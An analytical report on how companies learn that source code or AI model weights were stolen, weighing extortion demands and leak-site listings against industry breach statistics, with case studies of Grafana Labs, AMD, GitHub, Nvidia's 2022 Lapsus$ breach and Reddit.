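# Extortion Demands and Criminal Leak Sites as the First Sign of Stolen Source Code and Model Weights

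## What it means to learn of a theft from the thief

In data extortion, someone copies a company's files and then demands money, or some other act, in return for not publishing, selling or keeping them. Sometimes the company first learns of the theft from the demand. This happened in May 2026 to Grafana Labs, which makes open-source software for displaying data. According to the company's *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026), an intruder began copying its code repositories at 13:28 UTC on 14 May. The extortionist published a demand at 20:57 on 15 May. The security team became aware of it at 08:30 the next morning, a Saturday, about 43 hours after the copying began, and needed nine more hours to confirm the claim.

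The company already knew that something was wrong. On 11 May, malicious code had reached its build machines through TanStack, a family of free programming libraries, and leaked credentials. Grafana Labs (2026) wrote that it detected this activity the same day and replaced a large number of access tokens. It missed one, which the intruder used. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the same attack hit two AI developers, OpenAI and Mistral AI.

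### Three ways to find out

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), a yearly report on the break-ins that the Google-owned security firm investigates, sorts cases by how the victim found out. In internal detection, the organisation discovers the compromise itself, through a security alert or an employee's report of something odd. In external notification, an outside party such as the police, a security company or an industry partner tells the victim. In adversary notification, which made up 14% of the firm's 2025 investigations, the attacker tells the victim, usually with a ransom note. Mandiant also measures dwell time, the number of days an attacker is in a system before being detected.

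In a recent example of internal detection, the German software company SAP said it had identified suspicious activity (Antoniuk, 2026, *Software giant SAP confirms cyber incident amid reports of source code breach*). The German Press Agency, which saw internal messages, found that SAP had warned employees about its environment on GitHub, where many companies keep their code, several days before the story broke. Antoniuk does not mention an extortion demand.

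Grafana Labs fits two categories because its own staff detected the intrusion, but the extortionist told them about the copying. The choice of category may not matter much for counting break-ins, but it matters a good deal for judging how useful a demand is as a warning, since the company had spent four days believing that it had dealt with the problem.

### Why nobody misses a copy

Copying files, unlike stealing a server, leaves the originals in place, so the programmers and products that depend on them keep working. The only trace is a log entry showing which account read which files, when, and how much data it sent where. That entry helps only if the company records it, keeps it and has someone looking. Theft of source code is easy to overlook because developers' laptops and build machines copy whole repositories all day. The intruder at Grafana Labs worked through one of the company's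 own automation accounts.

Even when staff knew where to look, they needed time to find out what had been stolen. Grafana Labs finished reviewing its repositories for data loss on 3 June, eighteen days after it first saw the demand. Much of its code was already public, but the stolen material also included private code for internal tools and cloud features, as well as repositories where some teams kept operational records and business contacts.

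### From break-in to publication

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that only the attacker's key can unlock them. In double extortion, the attacker also copies data out beforehand and threatens to publish it, so even a victim with good backups has a reason to pay. LockBit and Medusa, two gangs that work this way, lease their software to affiliates, who carry out the break-ins. *Inside LockBit* (Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues, 2025) examines LockBit using a leaked database from the gang's management panel. *#StopRansomware* (CISA, FBI and HHS, 2025), an advisory that the three US agencies last updated in August 2026, describes Medusa.

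LockBit's affiliates get in through exposed remote-access services, or with passwords obtained from earlier breaches and from malware. Medusa's affiliates recruit brokers who specialise in access to other people's networks, and offer them between $100 and $1 million. Once inside, the intruders list machines, shared folders and files, give themselves wider privileges and switch off defences. Medusa's affiliates do part of this with legitimate administration tools, which draw little attention. LockBit's tools then send selected files to cloud storage over encrypted web connections. The victim's systems work as usual up to this point.

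A ransomware attack usually becomes visible when the attackers encrypt the victim's files. LockBit's program locks the files it can reach, leaves a text file with instructions and replaces the desktop wallpaper. *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem*, a 2023 white paper by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and National Crime Agency, observes that many organisations do not know they are victims "until the very end of this process". In the ransom note, the attackers demand money or some other act in return for not publishing, selling or keeping the data. Attackers usually want money, though the group that stole from Nvidia in 2022 wanted the company to change a product. Medusa's note gives the victim 48 hours to make contact, according to Security Affairs' *Medusa ransomware hit over 300 critical infrastructure organizations until February 2025*. If the victim doesn't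 respond, the gang phones or sends an email.

A victim that still does not pay can expect a listing, which is a public post that names it or offers its data for sale. Listings also appear on forums and messaging channels, but many gangs run their own leak sites, where they name victims and publish the data of those that do not comply. Medusa's site shows a countdown beside each name. Fortune (2025), quoting the first version of the US advisory, reported that the gang advertises the data to other buyers before the countdown ends and that a victim can pay $10,000 for one more day. To make its claim believable, a gang shows a proof sample, a small part of the stolen data or a list of its files, which may come with the note or the listing. When the time is up, the gang publishes the data, all at once or in instalments. Victims that pay do not appear on the leak sites, as NCSC and NCA point out,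 so a count of listings always understates the number of victims.

### Where leak sites came from

Ransomware gangs were threatening to publish stolen files before leak sites existed. Lawrence Abrams, founder of the security news site BleepingComputer, told KrebsOnSecurity (2019) that gangs had made this threat for years without carrying it out. A gang called Maze carried it out in November 2019, releasing almost 700 megabytes of files from the security-staffing company Allied Universal on a hacking forum after the company let a deadline pass. That was reportedly a tenth of what the gang had stolen, with the rest to follow if the company did not pay, according to Dissent (2019) in *Allied Universal Breached by Maze Ransomware, Stolen Data Leaked*, a blog post relaying Abrams's own report.

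In mid-December 2019, the Maze gang opened a website naming eight companies that had declined to pay. For each company, it listed the date of infection, several stolen documents, the amount of data Maze claimed to have taken, and the names and network addresses of the infected servers. KrebsOnSecurity verified that at least one of the eight had recently suffered a Maze infection that the press had not yet reported. The security company Sophos counts Maze among the first gangs to publicly carry out a threat to publish stolen data, and *Organised Cybercrime*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, describes how quickly others adopted the method.

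The eight companies learned little from the site because Maze had already infected their servers and demanded money. In double extortion, a listing mostly informs others, such as customers, journalists, regulators and rival thieves.

### When nothing stops working

In data-theft extortion, the attacker copies the data and threatens to publish or sell it, without encrypting anything. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* traces the large-scale version to early 2021, when the CL0P gang exploited a flaw in a file-transfer product and stole data from its users. The tactic was still fairly new then. By 2023, the NCSC and NCA found that criminals were choosing whichever method suited the victim: encryption for a logistics company that cannot operate without its data, theft alone for a health service whose patients want privacy.

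In the last quarter of 2025, four of the six most frequent entries on Coveware's list of attackers were actors who steal data without encrypting it, yet 68% of its cases still involved encryption. Coveware handles extortion cases for victims, and its figures cover only its own clients. Of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, 10% involved data-theft extortion without encryption and 13% involved ransomware. Coveware expects some gangs to return to encryption because victims pay more readily when their systems are down. Software developers may be an exception, because copies of their code sit on many programmers' machines. Encrypting one copy gains the attacker little, but threatening to publish the code still gives the attacker leverage.

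Victims notice encryption the day their systems stop working, but when attackers only copy data, the extortion demand may be the only visible sign of the attack, and the attackers choose when to send it. In the first half of 2025, a group phoned employees, talked them into giving access to their companies' cloud applications, and copied the data. The extortion notes came so much later that Google's analysts track the extortion under a separate name from the theft. Sometimes the victim also has no logs to check, because the whole attack took place outside its network. Coveware notes that this is often the case in CL0P's campaigns.

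An empty threat is also easier to make by email, because an email does not prove that somebody got in, as locked servers do. The victim therefore has to rely far more on the proof sample. In May 2026, a group calling itself TeamPCP offered GitHub's internal code for sale, claiming to have about 4,000 private repositories and asking for more than $50,000. NDTV Profit's *GitHub Investigates Major Cyberattack Amid Claims Of Stolen Source Code Sale* (2026) reports that the group backed its claim with file lists and screenshots of repository names, and promised samples to serious buyers.

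### What there is to steal from an AI developer

A current AI model is stored as a set of large files of numbers, called the model weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model performs well, and anyone who has them can run the model without its developer. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, fills about 140 gigabytes. Training code is the software and settings the developer uses to train, fine-tune, test and serve the model. It is mostly text, takes up far less space than the weights, and usually sits in repositories like any other source code, so the Grafana Labs case applies to it almost unchanged. During training, the software also saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at one point in the run, so that a crash does not destroy weeks of work. A long run can leave many checkpoints, and a late one may be worth nearly as much to a thief as the finished model.

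Many developers keep their code in a hosted repository and train on processors rented from a cloud provider, which stores the checkpoints in its data centre. Contractors who fine-tune, test or host the model may hold credentials for that storage, or copies of the files. Knowledge of a theft can therefore be split among these parties. The cloud provider can see traffic leaving its data centre but may not know which files matter, while the developer knows that but depends partly on the provider for logs. A contractor whose laptop gave the thief a way in may see neither the traffic nor the logs. Copying a checkpoint does not interrupt the training run, so the engineers watching it may not notice the theft.

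LLMjacking is a different crime, in which someone uses stolen credentials to use or resell another party's paid access to AI models. The weights stay with the developer, and the account holder may notice the charges, whereas a developer whose weights are copied receives no such bill.

### Deciding whether the demand came first

The first sign of a theft is the earliest evidence of it that reached the company. A demand qualifies only if it came before the company knew of the theft, so three dates must be kept separate: when the theft happened, when the company learned of it, and when the attacker made the demand. The grade is "shown" if the dates put the demand before the company's knowledge, "contradicted" if the company already knew, whether through its own staff or an outside party, and "not known" if the dates needed to decide are missing.

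| Case | Theft or intrusion | Company knew | Attacker spoke | Demand as first sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grafana Labs, copying of code | From 14 May 2026 | 16 May 2026 | 15 May 2026 | Shown |
| Grafana Labs, the intrusion before it | 11 May 2026 | 11 May 2026 | 15 May 2026 | Contradicted |
| AMD, graphics files | No date given | No date given | December 2019 | Not known |
| GitHub, internal repositories | No date given | By 19 May 2026 | May 2026 | Not known |

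The table includes the chipmaker AMD because its case looks stronger than it is. SiliconANGLE's *Internal AMD source files surface online after data breach* (2020) quoted a March 2020 company statement that someone had contacted AMD in December 2019 and claimed to have test files for its current and future graphics products. Some of the files had since appeared online. AMD did not say whether it had noticed anything before the contact, so its statement does not establish that it first learned of the theft from the thief. It also did not say whether the December message asked for money. The documented request is a public one on GitHub. PC Gamer's *Stolen AMD graphics files are being ransomed* reported that the thief offered there to settle with AMD or any other buyer, and otherwise to release everything free.

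GitHub confirmed unauthorised access after TeamPCP's claims had spread, but it may already have known by then. Companies often investigate for days before they say anything in public, and NDTV Profit does not give a date for GitHub's own discovery.

Most of these dates come from the victims, and a victim looks better if it found the breach itself. A company that admits it learned of the breach from the extortionist is therefore easier to believe than one that claims it already knew. Grafana Labs admitted this, published its timeline to the minute, and gave Mandiant access to its logs for a separate review. Grafana Labs says the review confirmed the findings of its internal investigation.

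## How often attackers are the first to tell, and how late

Attackers are the first to tell only a minority of companies about a break-in. In the cases that Mandiant investigated in 2025, 52% of victims detected the compromise themselves, 34% heard of it from an outside entity, and 14% heard of it from the attacker. A year earlier, 43% detected it themselves and 43% heard of it from an outside entity, which leaves the same 14% for attackers.

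The 14% combines ransomware victims, 44% of whom learned of the attack from the attacker (down from 49% in 2024), with all other cases, where the share was 10%. The ransomware share is higher partly because Mandiant counts the encryption itself, as well as a demand, as disclosure by the attacker.

The table sets out Mandiant's figures by who was the first to tell the victim.

| 2025 investigations | Victim's own staff | Outside entity | Attacker |
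|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 52% | 34% | 14% |
| Ransomware cases | 41% | 15% | 44% |
| All other cases | 53% | 37% | 10% |
| Median dwell time, all cases | 9 days | 26 days | 7 days |
| Median dwell time, ransomware cases | 12 days | 8 days | 5 days |

Mandiant also gives a median of 25 days for all external notifications, which include those from both outside entities and attackers. The 26 days in the table are for outside entities alone. The two medians are oddly close. Attackers sent 14 of every 48 external notifications, with a median of 7 days, so including them should have pulled the combined median well below 26 days, unless nearly all of the slower half of attackers waited more than 25 days. The 7-day figure is the relevant one for judging demands.

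### From break-ins to thefts

These percentages cover break-ins of every kind, and investigators saw no sign of data theft in 60% of them. Someone worried about stolen code needs to know how often companies that did lose data first learned of the break-in from the attacker. Mandiant's other published figures are enough for a rough answer.

The firm found evidence of data theft in 40 of every 100 investigations. Attackers used the stolen data for extortion in 16 of those 40, 10 without encrypting anything and 6 in which they also encrypted the victim's systems. The firm recorded no extortion over the data in the other 24, or 60% of the thefts. Attackers were the first to tell the victim in 14 of every 100 investigations. That is at most 35% of the 40 thefts, because some of those 14 victims may not have lost data.

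The calculation depends on these assumptions:

- All the percentages have the same base, namely every investigation of 2025. If the firm left out cases in which it could not tell who noticed first, the 14 is slightly off.
- The 10 and the 6 do not overlap. The totals support this, because the firm counts 23 extortion cases per 100. That is the 13 ransomware cases plus the 10 with data-theft extortion alone, so the 6 with both must be among the 13.
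- Every victim that heard from the attacker had lost data. This is almost certainly too generous, since some gangs encrypt files without copying any, and it is the reason why 35% is a ceiling and not an estimate.
- Investigators found every theft in the cases they looked at. If an intruder's traces had already gone, a real theft would count as no theft, and the true percentage would be lower.
- Victims learned of the theft when they learned of the break-in, unlike Grafana Labs, which learned of the copying only from the demand. If such cases count too, the ceiling rises to 16 of 40 thefts, or 40%, because the firm recorded no extortion over the data in the rest.
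- No demand came after the firm had finished counting. Some of the 24 thefts without extortion may have led to one in 2026.

Splitting the 14 cases by type of attack narrows the range a little. The attacker was the first to tell in 44% of the 13 ransomware cases, or about 6, and in 10% of the other 87 cases, or about 9. (The unrounded figures add up to about 14.) An attacker who gets in touch without having encrypted anything is usually demanding money over data, so most of those 9 cases probably belong to the 10 with data-theft extortion. If they all do, the attacker was the first to tell in nearly nine out of ten cases of data-theft extortion. The share for thefts of all kinds would then be between 22% and 35%, depending on how many of the ransomware victims also lost data.

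A demand is a common first sign of theft when the thief wants money from the victim, but other thieves usually make no demand. The other 24 thefts did not necessarily involve valuable secrets. In many of its theft cases, Mandiant found that intruders had taken passwords and network information, which they needed to get further in. Source code can serve the same purpose. A group that Mandiant tracks as UNC6395 broke into a software provider, stole its customers' access tokens, and used them to download the customers' code repositories and search them for more credentials. Such a thief has a good reason to keep quiet, because the keys in the code stop working once the owner learns of the theft and replaces them.

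### Why seven days is not fast

Victims who heard from the attacker did so after a median of 7 days (5 in 2024), compared with 9 days for victims who detected the compromise themselves and 14 days (11 in 2024) for all cases. But the 7-day median covers only attackers who chose to make contact. If a thief copies a repository and never mentions it, the theft is counted under internal detection or outside notification, however many months that takes, or is never counted because nobody finds it. A company that suspects a theft therefore cannot take a week without contact from an attacker as a good sign.

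The ransomware figures are easy to misread in a similar way. Attackers announced themselves after a median of 5 days, while victims who caught ransomware intruders on their own took 12. If a gang encrypts everything on the fifth day, security staff have no more time to find it first, so the cases they do find tend to be those in which the intruder moved more slowly. The gap therefore doesn't show that staff are slower than criminals.

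For thefts without encryption, the typical wait before the attacker contacts the victim is probably longer than a week. The median was 7 days across all cases in which the attacker told the victim and 5 days in the ransomware cases, so it must be at least 7 days in the rest. Some attackers took much longer. In the campaign against users of Oracle's business software, intruders got in during August 2025 and extortion emails followed in September. Dwell time is counted from the first evidence of the intruder, not from the copying, so it doesn't measure how long the attacker had held a company's files when the demand arrived.

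Intruders who want to stay hidden usually take longer to discover. Mandiant gives a median dwell time of 122 days both for espionage cases and for North Korean IT workers, who get hired under false identities and draw salaries for the regime. Neither group gains by revealing itself early, because a spy would lose a source and an IT worker would lose a job. Espionage groups' share of the hacking groups Mandiant encountered doubled to 16% in 2025, and the firm names espionage and the IT workers as the main reasons the overall median rose.

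About 12% of all the break-ins went undetected for more than six months. Mandiant saw intrusions using BRICKSTORM, an espionage backdoor that intruders install on network equipment, go undetected for nearly 400 days, while organizations commonly delete logs after 90 days. By the time anyone investigates, the logs showing how the intruder got in have usually been deleted, and those showing what they copied in the early months may have been deleted too.

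### A check against IBM's survey

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) found a similar split in who tells the victim first, in a quite different sample of organisations surveyed after a breach. Their own security teams and tools identified 50% of the breaches and benign outsiders identified 31%. Attackers disclosed the other 19%, down from 24% the year before.

The 19% is somewhat misleading as a comparison, because only 51% of the breaches in IBM's sample began with a malicious attack. The rest came from human error or IT failures, where there is often no attacker to announce anything. If all the attackers' disclosures came from malicious breaches, attackers were the first to tell in 37% of those breaches. That figure is a ceiling, like the 35% for Mandiant's thefts, because criminals sometimes find data that an employee has exposed by mistake, and each such case would lower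 it. The two ceilings are surprisingly close for samples collected so differently. I would not read much into how close they are, but a share far above a third would be hard to reconcile with either.

Organisations in IBM's survey took a mean of 183 days to identify a breach that the attacker disclosed, while the median in Mandiant's cases was 7 days. Part of the gap comes from comparing a mean with a median. If nine victims hear from the attacker after 7 days and a tenth after 1,800, the median is 7 days and the mean is 186. But the sources also differ on whether victims learn of a breach sooner from the attacker or by finding it themselves. In IBM's survey, organisations that found the breach themselves were faster, at 172 days, the reverse of the order in Mandiant's cases. The mean reflects the longest delays, and a company planning its response should allow for them.

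Breaches that the attacker disclosed were also the most expensive, at $5.08 million on average, compared with $4.18 million for those the organisation's own team found. IBM presumes that these attackers had more time to do damage. The difference may also arise because attackers tend to announce themselves in the kinds of attack that cost most anyway, such as those that halt a company's operations.

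According to Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), a law firm's summary, the 2026 edition of the survey covers 602 breaches between March 2025 and February 2026, and the average time to identify and contain a breach rose only slightly, from 241 days to 247.

### Cases missing from the figures

In *Stay Ahead of Ransomware*, a review of four industry reports for the security-training organisation SANS, Chapman (2026) cautions that each report reflects the clients of the firm that wrote it, and that other organisations may see something different. Mandiant's data could understate internal detection, because a company whose staff remove an intruder within the hour may never call an outside investigator. It could also understate notification by attackers, because a company that receives a demand may settle it quietly through a negotiator.

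The share of victims who first learn of a breach from the attacker depends on which cases are counted. Ransomware was involved in 13% of Mandiant's investigations but 48% of the more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which combines data from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and investigation firms. Among Mandiant's clients, attackers were the first to tell 44% of ransomware victims and 10% of the others. If those rates held for Verizon's mix of cases, attackers would be the first to tell about 26% of all victims, instead of 14%. This estimate is crude because the two firms define their cases differently. Small companies may also detect intruders better or worse than large ones, and they made up about 96% of the ransomware victims of known size in Verizon's data, according to *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026),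 a digest by the security company SOCRadar.

None of these sources includes thefts that nobody ever discovered, and this omission inflates the share in which attackers were the first to tell. In every undiscovered theft, the thief either kept quiet or sent a message that never reached anyone who understood it. If there was one unnoticed theft for each one Mandiant found, attackers were the first to tell in at most 14 of 80 thefts, or 17.5%. The one-to-one ratio is only an illustration, and nobody knows the real one.

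### What leak-site counts leave out

Counts of leak-site listings are an unreliable measure of how much theft is going on because they mostly leave out victims who paid. Mandiant gives this warning about its own counts and uses them only for broad trends.

The missing victims, those who paid, are a sizeable group. In Verizon's data, 69% of ransomware victims did not pay and 31% did. SOCRadar reports that analysts in the same study also compared the gangs' published victim lists with confirmed payments to cryptocurrency wallets, and found that only about 9% of each gang's listed victims had paid. SOCRadar suggests that gangs may be padding their lists to look more successful. That is plausible, but the gap between 9% and 31% would also appear if most victims who paid were never listed, or if some payments went to wallets that analysts had not identified.

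In *Showing the Receipts*, Cable, Gray and McCoy (2024) found almost $700 million in previously unidentified ransom payments by starting from the negotiators whom victims hire to deal with the gangs. Criminals try to hide where the money goes after a payment, but negotiators, who often buy and send the cryptocurrency, take less care to hide the steps before it. The researchers traced payments out of a cluster of Bitcoin addresses that probably belonged to one negotiator, then looked for similar payments nearby. Together with payments already on public record, this brought the total to about $917 million. Victims often prefer not to disclose an attack, and those who paid in time may not appear on a leak site or in any public list of payments.

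A count of listings can therefore miss real victims, include invented ones, and misrepresent which gangs are most active. In 2025, the Qilin gang posted the most listings, followed by Akira. But Mandiant found Akira's software in 15% of its ransomware investigations and Qilin's in only 5%. The listings alone don't show whether Akira's victims paid more often, Qilin was quicker to post names, or Mandiant's clients just happened to be hit by Akira more often.

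## Lapsus$ and Nvidia, 2022: a demand to change the product

In February 2022, a group called Lapsus$ copied files from Nvidia, which designs graphics processors for computer games and for training AI models. The group then publicly demanded that Nvidia change one of its products. Nvidia knew of the break-in before the group said anything in public, although people sometimes cite the case as one in which the thieves told the company that its source code had been stolen. Nvidia may not have known, however, what the intruders had copied.

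Lapsus$ had eight to ten known members in April 2022 and worked mainly from Britain and Brazil, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023). The Board, a US government panel with members from industry, heard from nearly 40 organisations and individuals. Lapsus$ made its announcements on Telegram, where it had tens of thousands of followers and ran polls on whom to attack next. A different group took up the Lapsus$ name in 2025.

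### From the break-in to the deadline

The attack took place on 15 February, according to Insurance Journal (2023), which carried Bloomberg's account of the later trial in London. The intruders took over contractors' accounts and stole a terabyte of firmware, the software built into a device. NVIDIA wrote in its *Security Notice* (2022) that it became aware of an incident on 23 February, eight days later. Some reporters confused the two dates. Fox Business' *Nvidia employee credentials, company data leaked in cybersecurity incident* dates the attack to 23 February.

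The public first heard of the incident on Friday 25 February, when The Telegraph reported that an apparent cyberattack had taken down some of Nvidia's systems for two days, including email and developer tools. Nvidia confirmed the same day that it was investigating an incident, but nobody outside the company knew yet whether the intruders had taken any data (Vumetric, *GPU giant Nvidia is investigating a potential cyberattack*, 2022). Russia had just invaded Ukraine, and some US officials at first suspected a Russian attack.

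Lapsus$ claimed responsibility on Saturday 26 February. According to HotHardware's *Hackers Threaten NVIDIA With 1TB Data Leak*, the group said it had a terabyte of Nvidia's data and wanted money for it, but did not publicly name a sum. It expected an answer by "Friday", presumably 4 March. Sims reported in *Nvidia attackers threaten to leak mining-limiter bypass algorithm* that the group had already posted part of the data by the end of the weekend.

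On Monday 28 February, Lapsus$ posted a longer announcement on Telegram, telling Nvidia to get in touch or see its files released, and asking for the product change. Nvidia publicly confirmed on Tuesday 1 March that the intruder had taken employee passwords and proprietary information and had "begun leaking it online". By Wednesday morning, Asian time, Lapsus$ had also demanded that Nvidia make its driver software open source. On Thursday, SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia Hacked* reported that Nvidia had not agreed to any of the demands.

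The group seems to have lost interest soon after the deadline. On the day of the deadline, BleepingComputer reported that hackers had published 190 gigabytes of what they said was Samsung's data. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that Lapsus$ typically demanded payment, rarely followed up and moved quickly to new targets. By the Board's count, the group released about 150 gigabytes of the terabyte it claimed to have taken from Nvidia. The group had said that the one folder it was threatening to publish held 250 gigabytes, so it cannot have published the whole folder unless the released files were heavily compressed.

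### What Lapsus$ wanted

The product change concerned cryptocurrency mining. Miners earned coins in a currency such as Ethereum, as it worked in 2022, by having their processors repeat a calculation called hashing, and a card that computed more hashes per second earned more. Nvidia's gaming cards were good at this, and miners bought so many that gamers struggled to find any. In February 2021, Nvidia therefore released a card with a limiter, called Lite Hash Rate (LHR), that halved the card's mining speed. By the end of the year, all of Nvidia's new gaming cards had one. The limiter was not meant to affect games, but Lapsus$ said it slowed them too, a claim HotHardware had not seen anywhere else.

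Lapsus$ demanded a firmware update that would remove the limiter from every card in the 30 series, Nvidia's range at the time. In return, it promised to "forget about the hw folder (it's a big folder)". The group claimed that this hardware folder held chip designs written in Verilog, a language for describing circuits, and details of the security processor on Nvidia's cards. SemiAnalysis called the threatened release a national security disaster because Chinese chip designers could have learned from the files, but said the Verilog might be encrypted. It added that a thief had once asked AMD for $100 million for similar files, which turned out to be incomplete and unreadable.

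Lapsus$ promised to hold back one folder, but its offer did not cover the driver code, the passwords or anything else it had taken. The group also changed its terms within two days, so a company that had rushed out the firmware update on Tuesday would have faced a new demand on Wednesday.

In the same announcement, Lapsus$ offered to sell a way around the limiter. The group had used Nvidia's source code to build a version of the driver without the limiter, and asked first $10 and later $1 million for it, according to SemiAnalysis. The Cyber Safety Review Board says that the group also wanted a share of the buyer's proceeds, and that nobody knows whether it made a sale. HotHardware and Sims both reported the offer alongside the demand, several days before the deadline, although the Board says the group tried to sell the driver after its extortion had failed.

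The two offers undercut each other, so their order matters. Anyone who paid $1 million for the bypass would have lost the money if Nvidia then removed the limiter for everybody. If a buyer spread the bypass widely, Nvidia would have had little left to protect by refusing the demand. A gang that cared mainly about being paid would probably have tried one before the other. Buyers also had reason to be wary, because a week earlier another supposed unlocker had turned out to contain malware.

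Lapsus$'s last and most sweeping demand was that Nvidia commit to making its graphics drivers for Windows, macOS and Linux completely open source, "from now on and forever", as quoted in Forkast's *Nvidia hackers threaten to unleash Ethereum mining limiter disabler*. A driver is the program through which an operating system controls a device, and open-sourcing it means publishing the code under a licence that lets anyone use and change it. The driver code was already circulating by 3 March, so Nvidia could no longer keep it secret by refusing. The group was still asking, in effect, for legal permission to use it. SemiAnalysis expected Western competitors to stay away from the stolen code because using it would be illegal, and a licence would have removed that obstacle.

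### Why Nvidia could not have given in quietly

A company can pay a ransom secretly through a negotiator, but Nvidia could not have met this demand secretly, because a firmware update goes to everyone who owns the card. Miners would have measured the difference within minutes of installing it, and they would have known why Nvidia issued it, because Lapsus$ had published its demand.

Changing a product also takes far more people than making a payment, which a chief executive, a lawyer and an insurer can settle. To remove the limiter from a whole range of cards, Nvidia would have needed its firmware engineers, testers and the manufacturers that build cards around its chips. To open-source a driver, a company also has to check every part of the code that it licensed from somebody else. Lapsus$ allowed only days for this work, which would take months.

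When a demand is for money, a negotiator can often bargain for a lower sum or more time. A demand to change a product leaves less room, because a card either mines at full speed or it does not. Nvidia could have offered to loosen the limiter or remove it from only some models, but either offer would also have been a public concession. Meeting such a demand is also hard to reverse. Owners who had the unrestricted firmware could decline to install a later version, and nobody can withdraw source code that others have lawfully copied.

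Removing the limiter would also have hurt gamers, who were not part of the dispute. Nvidia had introduced it for their benefit, and without it they would have had to compete with miners for cards again. Refusing such a demand is easier to defend in public than refusing to pay, because a company that refuses to pay must explain to customers why it let criminals publish their data to save money.

The demand to change the product may have been partly for show. Lapsus$ had an audience, and miners and free-software enthusiasts had wanted these changes before the theft. The group made its product demands on top of an ordinary demand for money, which it never dropped. Sowetan's *Teenager hacked Uber and Grand Theft Auto maker, London court hears* (2023) reports that prosecutors at the trial described the Nvidia blackmail as a demand for payment not to publish data, and SemiAnalysis reported that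 the group asked for payment first.

Reddit, the discussion site, faced a similar mix of demands in 2023. On 9 February, four days after learning of the breach, it announced that an attacker had tricked an employee into giving up login details and had accessed internal documents and code. In June, the ransomware gang BlackCat claimed the theft and demanded $4.5 million and the withdrawal of new charges for programs that read Reddit's data. Users and app developers were protesting against those charges at the time. The gang said that it had first written to Reddit on 13 April. Reddit did not announce the charges until 18 April, so the demand about them must have been added later, once they had become unpopular. Reddit could not have dropped the charges quietly either, since thousands of its forums had shut in protest in June.

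### What came out

SemiAnalysis gave the fullest list of the files Lapsus$ released. The files contained source code for Nvidia's drivers, including drivers for data-centre and AI processors, as well as documentation, some AI libraries, simulation tools and configuration files for the next generation of chips. Lapsus$ also released the code of DLSS, which uses AI to sharpen the picture in games. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms Hackers Stole Intellectual Property As DLSS Source Code Leaks Online* (2022) reports that an anonymous source sent TechPowerUp a screenshot of a folder of DLSS files, with C++ source files and a programming guide. Neither SemiAnalysis nor HotHardware mentions model weights.

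Lapsus$ also published password hashes for Nvidia's employees. A hash is a scrambled form of a password that a thief can sometimes reverse by guessing. Nvidia made all employees change their passwords.

The group presented this release as retaliation. It claimed that Nvidia had hacked it back and encrypted its machines with ransomware, but that it had kept a backup of the stolen data. The only evidence for this is the group's own word. Nvidia said that it had found no evidence of ransomware on its own systems, but that does not address what may have happened on the group's machines. Another possible explanation, though only a guess, is that Nvidia remotely locked or wiped a machine it did not recognise, and the thieves mistook this for an attack. Lapsus$ often connected its own computers to a victim's network and registered them there as company devices (Microsoft, 2022), then downloaded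 the stolen files to them. Many companies can lock or wipe registered devices remotely.

The theft also affected people outside the dispute. The stolen files included two code-signing certificates, which developers use to mark programs as their own so that Windows and security software can recognise where they came from. A thief who has a certificate and its secret key can sign any program in the developer's name. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, criminals later used Nvidia's certificates to sign malware, and the security company Malwarebytes was advising users about it by 15 March. In its notice, Nvidia recommended against trusting expired certificates, which suggests that these had expired and that some systems still accepted them.

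Meeting the demand over the hardware folder would not have prevented this, because the offer did not cover the certificates. Anyone who learns that a thief has copied their repositories should therefore check them for signing keys immediately and revoke any they find, whatever they decide about the demand.

### What alerted Nvidia

Nvidia said it learned of the break-in on 23 February, three days before Lapsus$ made its first public claim, on Telegram. Even if that date is wrong, Nvidia knew at least a day before the claim, because The Telegraph described the disruption on 25 February and Nvidia confirmed its investigation that day.

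Neither NVIDIA's notice nor the press that week explained how the company found out. The outage is the obvious candidate. Counting back the Telegraph's two days from 25 February puts its start on the 23rd. Microsoft observed that Lapsus$ often deleted a victim's systems after copying the data, to set off the victim's crisis response. The Cyber Safety Review Board also found that damage usually came before victims knew of the attack. If that happened at Nvidia, the first sign from the attackers was a broken email system rather than a demand.

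The discovery could equally have led to the outage. Companies often shut down their own systems when they discover an intruder, and Nvidia said it hardened its network shortly after the discovery. If so, something other than the outage alerted the company, perhaps a security tool or a tip from outside.

Lapsus$ may also have made a private demand before 23 February, but no source mentions one, and the little evidence available suggests it did not. Insurance Journal reports that the ransom demand came after the group had released its first 80 gigabytes. Microsoft also saw Lapsus$ join victims' crisis calls and use them to begin extortion, and a company holds such calls only once it has noticed something. The trial might have settled the question, because Nvidia's senior director for software product security gave evidence about the attack and produced an internal report on it. But the summary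 of that evidence in the Court of Appeal's *Arion Kurtaj v R* (2025) does not mention how Nvidia found out about the attack.

The eight days that passed before the discovery are easier to explain, because Lapsus$ preferred to log in with real accounts. Its members bought stolen passwords, paid employees and contractors for access, and phoned help desks posing as staff who needed a password reset. Some sent an employee repeated login requests, sometimes late at night, until the person approved one. Others took over a victim's phone number to receive login codes, and the group offered up to $20,000 a week to insiders at phone companies who would help. Once inside, the intruders looked for more passwords in shared documents, chat messages and code repositories. Because the accounts were genuine, much of the intruders' activity looked like ordinary work. At Nvidia, the accounts belonged to contractors,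 whose habits a company may know less well than those of its own staff.

A company can know about a break-in without knowing that anything was stolen, as Grafana Labs discovered. On 25 February, Nvidia said that it was still working out the nature and scope of the incident. It confirmed the loss of data on 1 March, by which time Lapsus$ had been boasting about it for three days. The public demand was therefore not the first sign of the break-in, but nobody outside Nvidia can tell whether it was the first sign of the copying. Nvidia may have found the copying in its logs before the boast, or it may have learned from Telegram that its source code had been taken.

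### Samsung, Microsoft and Rockstar

Lapsus$ published Samsung's files as a torrent, which lets downloaders share pieces of the files with one another, so no single website holds them. Cyber Daily and BleepingComputer both put the size at about 190 gigabytes. On 7 March, Samsung confirmed that the breach involved source code for its Galaxy phones and said that the files contained no personal information about customers or employees. It did not say when or how it had learned of the theft, so it may have first found out from the leak.

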